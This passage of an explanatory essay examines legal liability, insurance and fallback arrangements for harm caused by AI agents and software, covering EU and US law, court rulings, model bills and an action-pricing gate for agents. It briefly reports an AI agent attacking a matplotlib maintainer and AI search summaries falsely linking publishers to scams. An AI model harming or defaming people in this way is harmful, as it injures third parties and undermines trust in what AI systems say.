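The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers software and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, sets both kinds of time limit. Claimants have three years to sue after learning of the damage, the defect and who is responsible, but no more than ten years from the product's release, or 25 years for injuries that are slow to appear. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a court can presume that a product was defective or that the defect caused the damage. The directive covers injury, damaged property and lost personal data, so it would not help customers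 whose only loss was paying twice. It also exempts free software supplied outside any commercial activity, such as the date library.

The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns for stricter AI regulation, proposes a model bill for US states that would allow lawsuits for up to six years after the injury is discovered. The bill would also make a developer that publishes model weights liable for foreseeable catastrophic harm from any use of them, but only for five years after release. That period is shorter than the eight years it took to discover the Log4Shell software vulnerability.

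Winning a claim is worth little if the defendant can't pay. The American asbestos manufacturer Johns-Manville went bankrupt in 1982, and the trust that took over its debts has at times paid only about 5 per cent of the value of each claim. The volunteer who maintains the date library could not pay even that. Courts can let a victim collect the whole sum from any responsible party that still has money. A second model bill from the Future of Life Institute would let courts apply this rule to an AI system's developer, distributor and deployer, who would then divide the cost according to what each contributed to the harm.

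A loss may also be too small for one person to pursue. A German driver who buys 1,000 litres a year from stations that charge four cents more a litre because of pricing software loses €40, less than a lawyer charges for an hour. A class action can cover every driver in one case, but someone must still be able to show what the price would have been without the software. The institute's first bill would allow class actions and prohibit contracts that force victims into private arbitration.

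### Who answers for an agent under current law

Two courts considered in 2026 whose act it is when an AI system does something. They reached different answers, on quite different legal questions.

On 28 May a regional court in Munich ruled on Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries above its search results, after they had falsely linked two publishers to scams. German courts had long held search engines liable only after somebody notified them of an obvious violation. Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, explains that the court refused Google this protection because an overview contains statements that appear on none of the pages it cites. The court treated these as Google's own words. According to The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026), it also rejected Google's argument that users should check the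 answers themselves.

Whether a company is liable before anyone notifies it matters for slow harm, because a victim who hasn't heard of a false claim can't notify anyone. If the company is liable for its statements from the start, its liability also covers the months before the victim discovers the claim. But the court issued an interim injunction, which bars the company from repeating the claims and awards no damages. PPC Land reports that each violation can bring a fine of up to €250,000. Google has announced an appeal, according to Security Management, and Germany's Federal Court of Justice is due to consider a related case from Hamm.

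American libel law is harder on victims who are public figures, because they must prove actual malice, meaning that the publisher knew a statement was false or recklessly ignored the possibility. This test is awkward to apply to a sentence that no person wrote or read before it appeared. Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, is suing Google over statements by its AI tools, and *Defamation by AI Hallucination* (Calvert, 2026) describes his "sensational" theory for proving actual malice.

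On 4 August the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, lifted an injunction that barred a shopping agent made by the AI company Perplexity from Amazon's site, and sent the case back to the lower court. To obtain the injunction, Amazon had relied mainly on a federal law against unauthorised access to computers. The agent sends pictures of the user's browser to Perplexity's servers, which reply with instructions, according to a passage of the opinion quoted by ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026). The judges nevertheless held that it was "the user who 'accessed' Amazon's computers", not Perplexity, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026).

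The decision interprets one word in laws about hacking, on a preliminary record, and does not settle anyone's final liability. It therefore does not make users liable for everything their agents do. A court could accept the whole decision and still find a developer negligent for building an agent that damages other people's property.

Some members of Congress want to make such claims easier. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, reports that Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would help outsiders sue AI developers. The three sponsors of the SAFE AI Act, which goes further, released an outline of it on 19 November (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*). Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, write that it would hold developers liable for unintended actions that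 their models take against third parties. On 4 December the bill was still a discussion draft with one Republican backer, and most of its measures would start 18 months after it became law.

Much will depend on how the final text defines "unintended". The attack by an agent on a matplotlib maintainer fits the word well, at least if its operator's account is true. The agent that released the date library did exactly what the volunteer asked, and only the consequence was unintended. Ramakrishnan's proposed rule has a similar gap. It would let a victim go before a jury without further proof that the developer was careless if a model did something that closely resembles an intentional wrong or a crime, or that clearly falls short of the safety people can legitimately expect. A fault that passed every test and appeared only when the clocks changed six months later might not meet either condition.

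Strict liability would avoid arguments about carelessness, because the developer pays for harm whether or not it took care. Some worry that this would discourage innovation, but according to a commentary from the Institute for Law & AI, strict liability only makes developers pay for the harm they cause. That is a fair point about a company that sells its model at a profit, but it is weaker for makers of open software and published weights, who collect little of the benefit and would have to pay for all of the harm.

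As Lawfare points out, the threat of large liability judgments also encourages companies to adopt safer practices before any harm occurs. Delay weakens that threat. Suppose a fault will cause €100 million of losses eight years from now. A company that discounts future money by 10 per cent a year would value that bill at about €47 million today. If there is an even chance that anybody traces the fault, and half the victims then claim, the company expects to pay less than €12 million in today's money.

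### Insuring what agents do

Insurance can compensate victims when a defendant lacks the money, but insurers are cautious about AI. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, issued optional exclusions for generative AI that took effect in January 2026. A business's general liability policy may therefore no longer cover harm caused by its AI agent. A few specialists sell separate cover. One, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, has agents tested against its own safety standard before covering them.

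Insurers have reason to be cautious when many customers use the same model. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 firms, each with a 1 per cent chance a year of losing €100,000 through an agent's mistake. If the mistakes are independent, the insurer expects about 100 claims a year, costing €10 million, and will almost never see more than 140, costing €14 million. If all the firms run one model with a 1 per cent chance a year of failing everywhere at once, the expected cost is still €10 million a year, but the insurer owes €1 billion if the model fails. Insurers limit this risk by capping what they pay, and victims bear any losses above the cap.

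Slow harm is also hard to insure. Many professional liability policies cover only claims made while the policy is in force, so a firm that changes insurers between April and October may have no cover for an October claim over an April release. Policies without that restriction can ruin the insurer. Lloyd's of London lost about £8 billion between 1988 and 1992, partly because of asbestos claims on policies written decades earlier.

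The insurance researcher Chen (2026), in *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents*, proposes pricing each action before the agent takes it. The price, or toll, compares the action with a safe default that the contract fixes in advance, such as saving a draft instead of sending an email:

toll = risk of loss with the action − risk of loss with the safe default

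The agent starts with a budget for the total toll of its actions. Before each action, a gate estimates the toll, deliberately erring on the high side. If the budget covers the estimate, the gate deducts it and the agent goes ahead. Otherwise the gate blocks the action, substitutes the safe default or refers the decision to a person. Chen proves that if there is a 95 per cent chance that none of the estimates is too low, there is at least a 95 per cent chance that the true total stays within the budget.

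The scheme also deals with harm that builds up in small steps. The toll depends on the total exposure the agent has already created, so splitting an action into smaller ones doesn't reduce the total charge. If reaching E thousand people costs E² euros in total, contacting 2,000 people at once costs €4. Contacting 1,000 and then another 1,000 costs €1 and then €3. An operator can still lower the toll by using a second company with its own contract, unless the insurer adds the two companies' exposure together.

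Chen states the assumptions openly, and the date library breaks most of them. The calculation adds up losses to a fixed end date, so a contract that ended in September would count none of the losses in October. The insurer has to see the total exposure and attribute it to the agent before pricing the next action, but nobody knows where the library's copies went. The estimates have to come from a simulator, a causal model or past records. A simulator that leaves out the repeated hour would price the April release at almost nothing, and the budget guarantee would fail. The scheme is better suited to refunds, payments and trades, whose losses show up in a ledger within days.

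### Charging for disasters that nobody could pay for

Some possible losses are larger than any company or insurer could cover. Liability does little to discourage such risks, because a bankrupt company pays the same for a disaster that costs ten times its assets as for one that costs a thousand times. To address this, the legal scholar Gabriel Weil suggested in 2024 that when an AI system causes a smaller harm that could easily have been a catastrophe, the court should add punitive damages for the catastrophe the developer risked.

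Suppose a system has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a $1 trillion loss, an expected loss of $100 million. It also has a 1 in 10 chance of causing a smaller failure of the same kind. If a court would add $1 billion to the damages for the smaller failure, the developer's expected payment for the large risk is also $100 million, and it has to take that risk seriously while it can still pay.

There are serious objections to the proposal. American courts normally award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless behaviour. The US Supreme Court also held in 2003 that such awards should rarely reach ten times the ordinary damages, and in this example the award would be a hundred times the $10 million cost of the smaller failure. Weil accepts that the law would have to change. A harder problem is that a jury would have to estimate the 1 in 10,000 probability, and an estimate of 1 in a million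 would cut the award from $1 billion to $10 million. The proposal also works only if a smaller failure occurs and is discovered before the catastrophe. Ramakrishnan argues more generally that changing the rules of tort liability, whether through the courts or legislation, would not remove some of its limits as a way of governing AI.

### Keeping things running without knowing the cause

Compensation arrives late, if at all, and in the meantime people need wages, electricity and medicine. Some protections work before anyone knows what went wrong. A company whose payroll system fails can pay everyone the same as last month and correct the differences later. A billing firm can hold any batch of charges that looks too high, but a repeated hour of charges adds only about 4 per cent to a day's total, so a limit tight enough to catch it would also cause false alarms.

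In June 2017, destructive software called NotPetya spread through an update to a Ukrainian accounting program and disabled the computers of the shipping company Maersk. Maersk took ten days to reinstall 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs. Its chairman, Jim Hagemann Snabe, said the following January that volumes had fallen by only 20 per cent in that time because staff handled the rest by hand. That figure is the company's own, and the attack still cost it between $250 million and $300 million. Staff could do the work by hand because they knew how to route containers without the system, but employees may lose that skill after years of leaving the job to an agent.

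The attack wiped nearly all the Maersk servers that held records of its users and their access rights. One in Ghana survived by luck, because a power cut had taken it offline. A firm can get the same protection deliberately by keeping one copy disconnected, or by buying from suppliers that run different software from one another.

Different suppliers can make the same mistake. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had students at two universities independently write 27 programs from one specification, then ran each program on a million test inputs. At least two programs failed on 1,255 of them, far more than independent errors would explain, and in the worst cases eight failed together. Two AI models that learned from much of the same code may well share more mistakes than the students did. A second agent from another company is therefore a weaker fallback for payroll than an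 old program and a few employees who can use it. A firm can test the old program by running payroll without the agent once or twice a year, which also keeps the employees in practice.
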